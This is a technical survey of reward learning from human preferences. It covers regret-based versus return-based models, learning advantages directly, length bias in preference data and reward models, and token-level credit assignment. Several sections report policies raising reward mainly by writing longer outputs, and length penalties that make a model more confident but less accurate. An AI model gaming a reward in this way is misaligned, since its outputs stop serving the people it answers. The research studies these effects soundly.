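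The regret model can still favour a shorter clip. If every decision adds 0.1 to the regret, a clip of 40 steps has a regret of 4 and a clip of 120 steps has a regret of 12, so the model predicts a strong preference for the shorter one. Averaging the regret over steps would rate the two clips equally. Under the regret model, extra length therefore makes no difference only when the additional decisions are optimal.

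Ending a text is also a decision. If an answer is complete after 40 tokens, the end token has an advantage of zero, and padding has a negative advantage. If the answer still lacks something important, ending it has a negative advantage. The right length can therefore vary by prompt without a separate length term.

Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model reduces to comparing sums when both clips start in the same state, both reach the end of the episode, and the transitions are deterministic. The starting values are then equal and the final values are zero, so only the total rewards differ. (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that a shared start is enough to cancel the starting values, but the values of the final states still matter if the clips stop early.)

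If each token counts as an action, two complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions, so the regret model predicts the same preferences between them as a sum of the true token rewards. The model changes what the numbers learned for individual tokens mean, but not the rule for comparing finished texts.

### How people judged a delivery van

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock takes away 1. The game ends when the van reaches the destination (+50) or hits a sheep (−50). Participants saw these rewards displayed as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

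The researchers collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

Because the researchers had set the true reward, they could compute each clip's partial return and regret and test which predicted the labels better. On held-out labels, the average loss was 0.62 for the sum model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The sum model typically gave a probability of about 54% to the label a person chose, and the regret model about 56%. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pairs.

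A more flexible model, with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula, reached a loss of 0.55. Scaled so that the weight on partial return is 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the value of the final state and −0.53 on the value of the starting state. The regret model predicts 1 and −1, and the sum model predicts zero for both. People apparently cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the rewards along the way, but only partly allowed for how good its starting position was.

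### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask which preference model would make labels more informative if people followed it exactly. They call a model *identifiable* if unlimited labels on all pairs of clips of a given length would always reveal a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Regret can't fall below zero, and the clips with zero regret are exactly those that contain only optimal actions. With unlimited labels, these clips would rank highest, which would reveal the optimal actions in every state. Any reward function that fits the labels must rank the same clips highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

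The sum model lacks this guarantee, because preferences between equal-length clips can't determine the constant added to every step's reward. Under the regret model, the predicted preferences would change if the constant were large enough to make an agent avoid its goal, because steps towards the goal would then be mistakes.

The sum model can also fail when judges never make errors. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case. A judge who compares rewards prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing in both cases, so the labels are the same and can't be used to tell whether to gamble. A judge who follows regret prefers both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option when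 the prize is 11, and the safe option to both outcomes when it is 9.

Under the sum model, we can't infer the discount factor from preferences between single-step clips, because there are no later rewards to discount. This matters for language models because developers usually treat a response as one step.

The researchers then tested both models with limited data on 100 randomly generated grids. Each model produced its own labels and learned from them. With 30 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy on 83 grids and the sum model on 73. With 3,000 labels, the counts were 96 and 91.

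They also varied the clip length from 1 to 20 steps on 30 grids. With error-free labels, the regret model did better on clips of up to 6 steps and did better or about as well at 10. At 20 steps the two were similar, with the sum model sometimes slightly ahead. With noisy labels, the regret model generally did better. The sum model improved noticeably as clips got longer, perhaps because a longer clip shows more of the consequences of each decision. Both clips in a pair always had the same length, so this experiment doesn't test how either model performs when one clip is longer than the other.

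In another test, one model produced the labels and the other learned from them. Fitting the sum model to regret-based labels worked better than fitting the regret model to sum-based labels. The regret model may therefore be riskier when judges don't behave as it assumes.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most software for learning from clips assumes the sum model. If people actually judge by regret, what does that software learn? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, answer this by writing both models in the same form:

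$$P(1\succ2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t g(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t g(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

Training finds a function $g$ whose totals over the sequences explain the labels. If the labels depend on partial return, $g$ approximates the reward. If they depend on regret, $g$ approximates the optimal advantage, although it is still called a reward in the software.

This mistake would be harmless if the estimate were perfect. The highest optimal advantage in every state is zero, so zero is also the highest total that an agent can collect from any state. The agent gets that total by taking an optimal action at every step, so the best policies stay the same. An agent also learns faster from the optimal advantage than from the true reward, because the advantage already reflects each action's long-term consequences. It could even skip further reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest advantage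 in each state.

A learned estimate has errors, and comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the constant added to every step's value. In the earlier example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the learned values are both 1.5 too high, at 1.5 and −0.5. Choosing the action with the higher value in each state still leads to the goal. But an agent that maximises the total can step away and back forever, gaining 1 each round trip.

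### Zero-reward steps after termination

Knox and colleagues examine a remedy in which clips can run past the end of an episode, with the reward for every step after the end fixed at zero. A three-step clip might then contain one real move that reaches the goal and two zero-reward steps. Comparing it with a clip of three real moves gives information about the constant, just as comparing clips of different lengths does.

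They tested this on 30 random gridworlds with simulated judges whose preferences followed regret. An agent that treated the learned function as a reward performed poorly without the zero-reward steps. Adding them made it perform about as well as an agent that chose the action with the highest learned value, a choice that doesn't depend on the constant. The extra steps also brought the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

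The human labels from the delivery game show the same problem. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, the sum model scored −12.7 when the researchers left out pairs with clips that ended early, while the regret model scored 0.999. With those pairs included, both models reached near-optimal performance. In the 2024 version of the sequel, Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistaken use of the sum model works in variable-horizon tasks only with this uncommon change to the data.

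Setting the reward after the end to zero is still an assumption about the judge. Knox and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that finishing a task may free the agent to do something else of value, and people may take that into account. Zero is easier to justify if the learned function represents optimal advantage, because no choices remain after the end, so none can be worse than optimal. For complete texts, a sum of token rewards is already equivalent to padding with zeros, since the zeros don't change the total.

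### Loops with positive or negative totals

Even with zero-reward steps, errors in the learned function can make an agent seek or avoid the end of an episode. Knox and colleagues trace this to *loops*, which are clips that start and end in the same state. An agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum of rewards will never finish if any loop has a positive total, because it can repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish, because continuing forever would make its sum infinitely negative. Either behavior is harmful when the task calls for the opposite.

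They checked this rule in 1,080 training runs, using 90 tiny gridworlds, three dataset sizes, two clip lengths, and labels with and without noise. Treating the learned function as a reward and choosing the action with the highest learned value performed equally well in all but 75 runs. The rule correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those runs, and both approaches were near-optimal in the other two.

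These worlds had at most ten squares, and the researchers don't know what determines whether the best loop's total is positive or negative. A developer can use the rule to explain a failure, but not yet to choose training data that would prevent one.

### A response as one action

The sequel also reinterprets how developers train chatbots. A conversation has many turns, but developers usually train the model to maximise the score of its current response alone, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards should accumulate over the conversation. But if the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for what comes later, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct and the training code doesn't have to change.

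In this argument, Knox and colleagues treat a whole response as one action, so a 40-token response and a 120-token response each count as a single step. They regard writing the response token by token as a practical way to search a huge set of possible responses, and they take no position on whether to train that process as a reinforcement-learning problem. Treating the response as one action avoids the question of how to combine token rewards, but the score can still be biased by length, like any other whole-sequence score.

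*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea in RePO, a training method that uses negative regret as the preference score and has an update similar to DPO's. The rationale is that people judge a response against better alternatives they can imagine.

### What the judge and the computer need to know

Assmus and colleagues object that the regret model requires too much of judges, who would have to understand the environment well enough to estimate the advantage of every action. Their own model, described earlier, assumes only that judges add a rough estimate of future rewards to the rewards they see.

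The delivery game provides some evidence on this disagreement. Knox and colleagues designed it so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to find the best action from most squares. Regret still predicted their labels better than partial return did. They also tested a model close to the one Assmus and colleagues propose, which adds the final state's value to the partial return and leaves out the starting state's value. Reward learning with regret performed as well as or better than reward learning with this model. But the fitted weight of −0.53 on the starting state is about halfway between the two models, so people may not fully follow either. If the judge's estimate of the future is accurate, the two models agree when comparing two responses to the same prompt, because the starting value cancels.

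Scoring a clip by regret also takes more computation than scoring it with the sum model, which only adds up the network's outputs. Regret requires $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the current reward function, so a program has to work out the best policy again whenever training changes the rewards.

In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues approximate these values. Before training, they take a set of policies, 70 for the delivery game, and compute how much of each reward feature every policy would collect from each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's value under new weights is the weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value in the set approximates $V^*$. This worked in a small grid with six known features. Even there, the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so the researchers kept the reward function from the point where the loss was lowest.

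They acknowledge that scaling this up is an open problem, but point out that early inverse reinforcement learning also had to solve the task repeatedly and later became much more practical. In the sequel, they say that learning a reward this way for language models would require a differentiable approximation of the optimal advantage that stays accurate as the reward function changes.

### Learning advantages directly

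A developer can avoid most of this work by learning the advantage directly, without recovering a reward. But an advantage depends on how the environment responds to actions, so it is less likely than a reward to remain valid when the environment changes.

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a method from 2023, takes this approach and trains a policy without a separate reward model. As *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) explains, when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the optimal policy determines the optimal advantage:

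$$A^*(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

If each action is a token, these terms add up to DPO's score. That score can therefore also be read as a judgement of decisions, but the advantage here takes the penalty into account and can be positive. For example, if the reference policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the optimal policy gives the better one 0.9, that token has an advantage of about $0.59\beta$. A longer text can build up a positive score from many such choices, so the result that optimal steps add nothing no longer holds.

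*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that CPL also confuses optimal advantage with negative regret. The optimal advantage assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the current action. The paper defines negative regret as $Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^*(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}$ assumes that the agent will continue with the policy $\pi$ that produced the clip. If a poor driver takes the correct turn, the turn has an optimal advantage of zero, but its negative regret also reflects the mistakes the driver will probably make later. The paper argues that methods that ignore this difference mistake ordinary clips for optimal ones, and it proposes recording which policy produced each clip.

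Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, address a different problem. Labels on whole clips constrain only the total advantage of each clip, so many different divisions among its steps fit equally well. Most methods nevertheless use the learned values of single steps to train the policy. PAWS trains on the total. It raises the probability of every action in a clip with the same weight, proportional to

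$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ concentrates training on the best clips.

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with clips of 64 steps. With 500 comparisons, it succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the best competing method, 68% for CPL and 57% for imitating the data. Using the learned advantages of single steps instead of whole clips lowered success to 63–67%, depending on the network. With only 50 comparisons, PAWS succeeded about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for the best competitor. It also did better than the other methods on four simulated walking and running tasks with 500 comparisons.

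In a smaller test, ten people each labelled 50 pairs per task for two tasks. PAWS reached 82% to 86% on the door-opening task, compared with 77% for the best competitor. On the button-pressing task, it led by only one or two points, well within the margin of error.

These results give little evidence about whether people judge by regret. In the main experiments, the labels came from an expert policy's action probabilities. These correspond to advantages in the algorithm that trained the policy, so the simulated judge followed the advantage model by design. The loss is also the same as the sum model's, and nothing forces the highest learned value in each state to be zero, so the learned function could equally well be called a reward.

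Weighting whole clips also suited the data, because each clip came from one of four policies of different skill, so the actions within it tended to be of similar quality. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that finer weighting would be better for clips that mix good and bad actions.

PAWS also depends on clips of equal length. Adding a constant $c$ to every learned advantage multiplies the weight of a clip with $N$ steps by $e^{Nc/\lambda}$. This factor makes no difference when every clip has 64 steps, but with clips of different lengths it would favour longer or shorter ones, depending on the sign of $c$.

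## Whether a preference for longer outputs is an error

In most preference datasets, judges prefer the longer response more often than the shorter one. A developer should remove the influence of length from the score if length merely misled the judges, but doing so discards part of what they wanted if longer answers are often better. Each of the corrections described earlier rests on an assumption about which of these is true.

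Discussions of length bias often combine three claims: that judges favour longer responses, that reward models learn a stronger preference for length than the judges have, and that policy training then exploits this preference, so outputs grow longer than anyone wanted. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, a test of a reward model is weak evidence about what people like.

### How often the preferred response is longer

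*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measures how often the preferred response is the longer one in three datasets, shown in the first three rows below. The other rows come from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), which does the same for newer data.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|
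| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | Human judges | 55.7% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on a website | 59.6% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | Prompts that ask for a better and a worse response | 63.1% |
| olmo2-1b-prefmix (responses from many models) | A language model as judge | 55.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27B against 9B | The larger model's response counts as better | 87.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B against 0.6B | The larger model's response counts as better | 81.7% |
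| OLMo 2, 32B against 1B | The larger model's response counts as better | 43.8% |

When people choose between responses, their preference for length is mild. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examined HH-RLHF, a collection of about 169,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, and found that the preferred responses were longer by an average of 16 characters, or about three words. Giving a reward model the length as an extra input raised its ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 0.80. These figures are correlations, so they don't show whether people prefer length itself or something that long responses tend to contain.

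The largest imbalances in the table have nothing to do with anyone's taste. In the last three rows, the same two models wrote every pair, and the researchers labelled the larger model's response as better without judging it. If the larger model happens to write more, length predicts the label. Curci and colleagues give a formula for any feature that a response either has or lacks. Suppose the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of one model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the other's. A classifier that looks only at this feature can then predict the label with accuracy

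$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the preferred response in each pair always comes from the larger model. If 90% of the larger model's responses exceed 500 characters and 30% of the smaller model's do, a rule that labels responses over 500 characters as preferred is 80% accurate, however large the dataset. Mixing responses from many models reduces the problem because the wordier model doesn't always supply the preferred response.

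Training on data from fixed pairs also gave worse results. A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks after DPO on the judged mixture, but lost 0.1 points after DPO on data from fixed pairs. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers used length-normalised DPO, and the OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results although their preferred responses were not usually longer. On solutions to mathematics problems, a classifier that used only formatting separated preferred from rejected responses with a ROC-AUC of 0.83 for one pair and 1.00 for another.

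### Length and information

A longer answer may win because it tells the reader more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, build this idea into a definition of quality:

$$Q(y\mid x)\propto D(y\mid x)+H(y\mid x)$$

$D$ is *desirability*, the probability that a judge would accept the response, which depends on properties like correctness and consistency but not on length. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the response, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text couldn't have been predicted from the prompt. Information mass tends to rise with the number of words, but repeating the same text adds nothing.

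To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts from AlpacaEval under different instructions and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to a single copy, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. So length without relevant information didn't help, at least with this judge.

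The judge was also GPT-4, which limits what we can infer about people from the experiment. In one case Hu and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose a much shorter answer. They also wrote a short instruction asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, which raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. Whether this gain reflects much better answers or a weakness in the judge depends on whether people agree with GPT-4's choices.

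Their measure of information, entropy, measures unpredictability, but an unpredictable detail may be useless to the reader. Asking for a detailed answer may also change its accuracy or organisation, so the experiment may not vary information alone.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless want evaluations to remove the effect of length. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a reference answer of similar length. They used it to test the open Tülu 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. DPO improved the win rate on both AdapAlpaca and AlpacaEval, but by more on AlpacaEval, where length can contribute. Matching lengths is a good way to test whether a model makes better use of a given amount of text, but it leaves out improvements that come from writing more of what the reader needs.

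### Whether reward models exaggerate the preference

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their three datasets and used it to score eight responses to the same prompt. The correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The preference for length looks far stronger in these scores than in the data, where the longer response won 56% to 63% of the time.

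But a correlation and a win rate measure different things. As explained earlier, a reward model that can detect only length learns a score gap that exactly matches the judges' preference for longer responses. Yet it always scores the longer response higher. A high correlation with length may therefore mean that the model has learned too little about quality, rather than too much about length. This probably applies to the WebGPT model, which predicted only 61.5% of the labels correctly.

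A change to the training data gives better evidence that the models exaggerated the preference for length. The researchers added pairs containing one response to the prompt and one response to an unrelated prompt, and labelled the relevant response as better. The correlations between length and reward fell to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43. Accuracy rose by one point on WebGPT and 2.6 points on Stack, and stayed at 80% on RLCD. If predicting the judges' choices required as strong a dependence on length as the original models had, accuracy should have fallen.

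Their analysis of individual training pairs supports the same conclusion. The reward models assigned nearly equal scores to the two responses in most pairs, which suggests that they had trouble learning from those pairs. Most of their confident predictions favored the longer response, including most of the confident mistakes. The models may have learned to favor length from a small set of easy pairs in which the longer response won, and then applied that rule too widely.

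Balancing the data by length gave mixed results. The researchers discarded pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between reward and length to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 62%, so the model had learned something besides length. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though length no longer predicted the label. A simple preference for length in the labels can't explain that correlation, but length may still stand in for other features that the model uses.

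### How much of the gain from training is length

Policy training amplifies even a mild preference for length, as described earlier. Long outputs alone therefore don't prove that the reward model exaggerated anything.

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, which increased the average output length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82 points, but responses of similar length improved by only 0.02.

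The improvement at similar lengths accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. On Stack, the original outputs were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to gain by writing more. The estimates for WebGPT and Stack are less reliable because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a stronger penalty, which kept lengths closer to the original. The shares were 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack in that test.

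This is good evidence that the policies raised their reward largely by writing more. It doesn't show that the longer responses were worse, since the measurement uses the reward model's own scores. To compare quality, the researchers had 12 simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, choose between responses. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

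Here $L$ is a target length, so the reward is highest when the response has exactly $L$ tokens. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of the original model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight responses from the original model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

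The length-only reward did about as well as a reward learned from thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward models captured only shallow aspects of human preferences. The last row complicates the idea that the judges simply rewarded length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight original responses averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won. The policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens but won 56% of the time, so training must have changed the responses in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the policy met its length target by adding description. Without the penalty, the responses were longer, but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

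On Stack, the policy trained with length-balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy, and still won 57% of comparisons between the two. The simulated judges may have favoured longer outputs, which would make this win more impressive. On RLCD, the policy trained with balanced data wrote slightly less than the ordinary one and won only 44% of the time.

### Reward models that penalise length

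Since Singhal and colleagues' work in 2023, developers have filtered training data to reduce the preference for verbose responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They used grade-school mathematics problems because a solution can be made longer without changing whether its answer is correct.

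A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers selected one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, with more explanation but the same answer. The rewritten solutions averaged 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and, separately, with the verbose correct one. A reward model that judged solutions only by correctness would do equally well on both comparisons.

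The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the correct solution scored higher. Its last column gives the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 0.30 |
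| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 0.27 |

The oldest model couldn't recognise a correct solution when the lengths were similar, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was much longer. Extra explanation made the four newer models more likely to choose a wrong answer, by 25 percentage points in the worst case.

Scores from all five models nevertheless correlate positively with length on RewardBench 2. That correlation pools different prompts and doesn't hold content fixed, so it may partly reflect good answers that needed to be longer. A developer who relied on it would conclude that the newer models still favour length and might add a length penalty to models that already penalise verbosity.

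Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the training data was filtered. This is plausible, but they didn't train matched models with and without the filtering. A padded solution to a simple problem may also deserve a somewhat lower score, and rewriting can introduce mistakes into the explanation. Even so, a small flaw in presentation shouldn't outweigh a wrong answer.

Removing one direction, which separates verbose from concise solutions, from each reward model's internal state reduced the effect. Accuracy on verbose solutions rose to 75.5% for the AllenAI model and 81.4% for the larger Skywork-Qwen model, and accuracy on concise ones changed little. For DeBERTa, accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from length.

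Bu and colleagues, who proposed the adaptive correction mentioned earlier, had warned in 2025 that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and hurt later performance. The reversal in the newer reward models fits that warning.

### How a length correction can worsen another flaw

Even a well-measured length penalty can do harm if length is related to other things the reward model gets wrong. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, several of the same researchers (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a length penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens, with four training runs each for $\lambda$ = 0, 4 and 8.

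As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of whether an answer was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without a penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy.

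The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*. They think it happens because a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues found direct evidence of that tendency. When they put "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer, the five reward models became, on average, about 23 percentage points less likely to prefer it to a wrong one.

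A simplified calculation shows how training can move towards a flaw that no one touched. Suppose that a response's score depends on its length and its confidence with weights $g=(g_1,g_2)$, and that these two features follow a joint normal distribution among the original model's responses, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best policy under the usual penalty then shifts their averages by

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma g$$

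Suppose both weights, both variances and $\beta$ equal 1, and longer responses tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.6. Training then raises average length and average confidence by $1-0.6=0.4$ each. Without the weight on length, training would lower average length by 0.6 and raise average confidence by 1.0, so the preference for length reduces the gain in confidence by 0.6.

If longer responses were more confident instead, with a covariance of +0.6, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.6 to 1.0. Whether a correction helps can therefore depend on which language model the developer trains, even when the reward model is the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. On a fixed set of benchmark responses, a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another flaw can give identical results, even if the evaluator knows the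 true quality of every response. They recommend training or selecting responses with the corrected reward and then measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length and quality. (Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It didn't change significantly in their experiment.)

They also tested Huang and colleagues' regression on length by using it to select the best of many responses. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across responses pooled from all prompts. Within individual prompts, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction that had been. On mathematics problems, the correction reduced one model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

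The GRPO experiment doesn't cleanly test the removal of an unwanted preference for length, because its reward model is one of the four that penalised verbose solutions. The researchers may therefore have added a penalty where there was little or no excess preference to correct. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because shorter answers left the model less room to work out the facts before answering. Either way, the experiment shows that shorter outputs aren't enough to establish that a correction worked. The researchers also surveyed 30 published studies of bias corrections and found evidence in five, including the work by Bu and colleagues, that true quality fell in at least one setting.

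### An experiment that would separate the claims

To learn whether people favour length itself, an experimenter could start with a short, correct answer and write two longer versions of equal length, one that only repeats and rephrases the original and one that adds relevant facts. People would then compare each longer version with the short answer, without knowing the purpose of the study. If they preferred the padded version, they would be favouring length itself. If they preferred only the version with more facts, a correction that removed all effect of length would discard part of their real preference. Hu and colleagues used a similar design to compare repeated and detailed answers, but with GPT-4 as the judge.

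The same pairs could show whether a reward model overvalues or undervalues padding and information relative to people. If people choose the padded version 45% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score gap of $\ln(0.45/0.55)\approx-0.20$, so a reward model that scores it 0.4 higher has the wrong sign. If people choose the version with more facts 70% of the time, the gap is about 0.85, and a reward model with a gap of 0.3 undervalues the information. This comparison avoids the problem with correlations because it measures people and the reward model on the same scale.

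Testing the effect of policy training would require outputs from before and after training. Editors could cut the trained model's responses to the average length from before training while keeping the important facts, and people could compare the cut and uncut versions. If they preferred the cut versions, training had added text that people didn't want.

If the true rate of preference for the longer output is 56%, about the rate in WebGPT, an experimenter would need roughly 540 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference from an even split. Requests for a one-sentence answer and requests for a full explanation would need separate samples, because a preference for longer outputs in one group could cancel a preference for shorter ones in the other.

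## Whether token rewards learned from whole-sequence labels help

A judge who prefers one answer to another doesn't say which words made the difference. Some methods still learn a reward for every token or phrase from such labels, because a single score at the end gives every token in a response the same weight in training. But it isn't obvious that the learned rewards are meaningful for individual tokens.

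### One label and many possible rewards

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a judge prefers "Canberra, of course" to "It must be Sydney". If we treat each word as a token, these two reward functions fit the label equally well:

| Word | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| of | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| course | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Total, preferred answer** | **1.5** | **1.5** |
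| It | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| must | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| be | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sydney | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Total, other answer** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

The second function assigns the same numbers to each answer's tokens, but in a different order, so the sum, average, maximum and minimum for each answer are unchanged. With the sum, both functions give the judge's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.62$. But the first function credits "Canberra", while the second gives most of the credit to "course" and rates "Sydney" above "Canberra".

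More comparisons help in practice. When token rewards are summed or averaged, each comparison pushes up the rewards of all tokens in the preferred answer equally. Tokens end up with different rewards because some appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and because the network generalizes from one answer to similar ones.

But a token's reward may depend on all the text before it, so even unlimited comparisons of complete answers can't determine it. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any number attached to an unfinished text $s$, with $\Phi=0$ for the bare prompt and for every finished answer. We can then change each reward to

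$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

When we sum the new rewards over an answer, the $\Phi$ terms cancel, so the total stays the same. The second function in the table comes from the first in this way, with $\Phi=-0.7$ after "Canberra", $-0.5$ after "Canberra, of" and $-0.2$ after "It must be".

Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on how training uses the rewards. The best policy is the same under both functions if training maximises the total reward, but a method that uses only each token's own reward can go wrong. For example, the second function gives "It" a reward of 0.3 as a first word and "Canberra" only 0.2, so choosing the word with the higher reward leads towards the wrong answer. The gradient that Yang and colleagues use for prompts has this weakness.

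Early feedback can speed up training even when some of the credit goes to the wrong tokens, so a better policy does not prove that the credit is assigned correctly.

### Early results with small models

Yang and colleagues tested their token rewards on news summaries with the language model T5-small. They ranked the training summaries with Meteor, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, instead of using human comparisons. They evaluated the results with ROUGE, another overlap measure. The table gives the average ROUGE-L score over three training runs on two datasets.

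| Training method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Token rewards, average | 38.17 | 26.33 |
| Token rewards, soft minimum | 38.01 | 26.30 |
| Token rewards, sum | 37.93 | 25.90 |
| Token rewards, soft maximum | 37.26 | 25.58 |
| One learned reward per summary | 37.08 | 25.11 |
| PPO on Meteor after supervised training | 33.76 | 20.02 |
| Supervised training only | 32.58 | 24.70 |

The average beat the sum by 0.24 points on CNN/DailyMail and 0.43 on XSum. These gaps are small but probably not noise, since both methods had standard deviations below 0.1. The four aggregation functions also ranked in the same order on CNN/DailyMail with the larger T5-base model. Replacing Meteor with either of two ROUGE-based measures barely changed the results.

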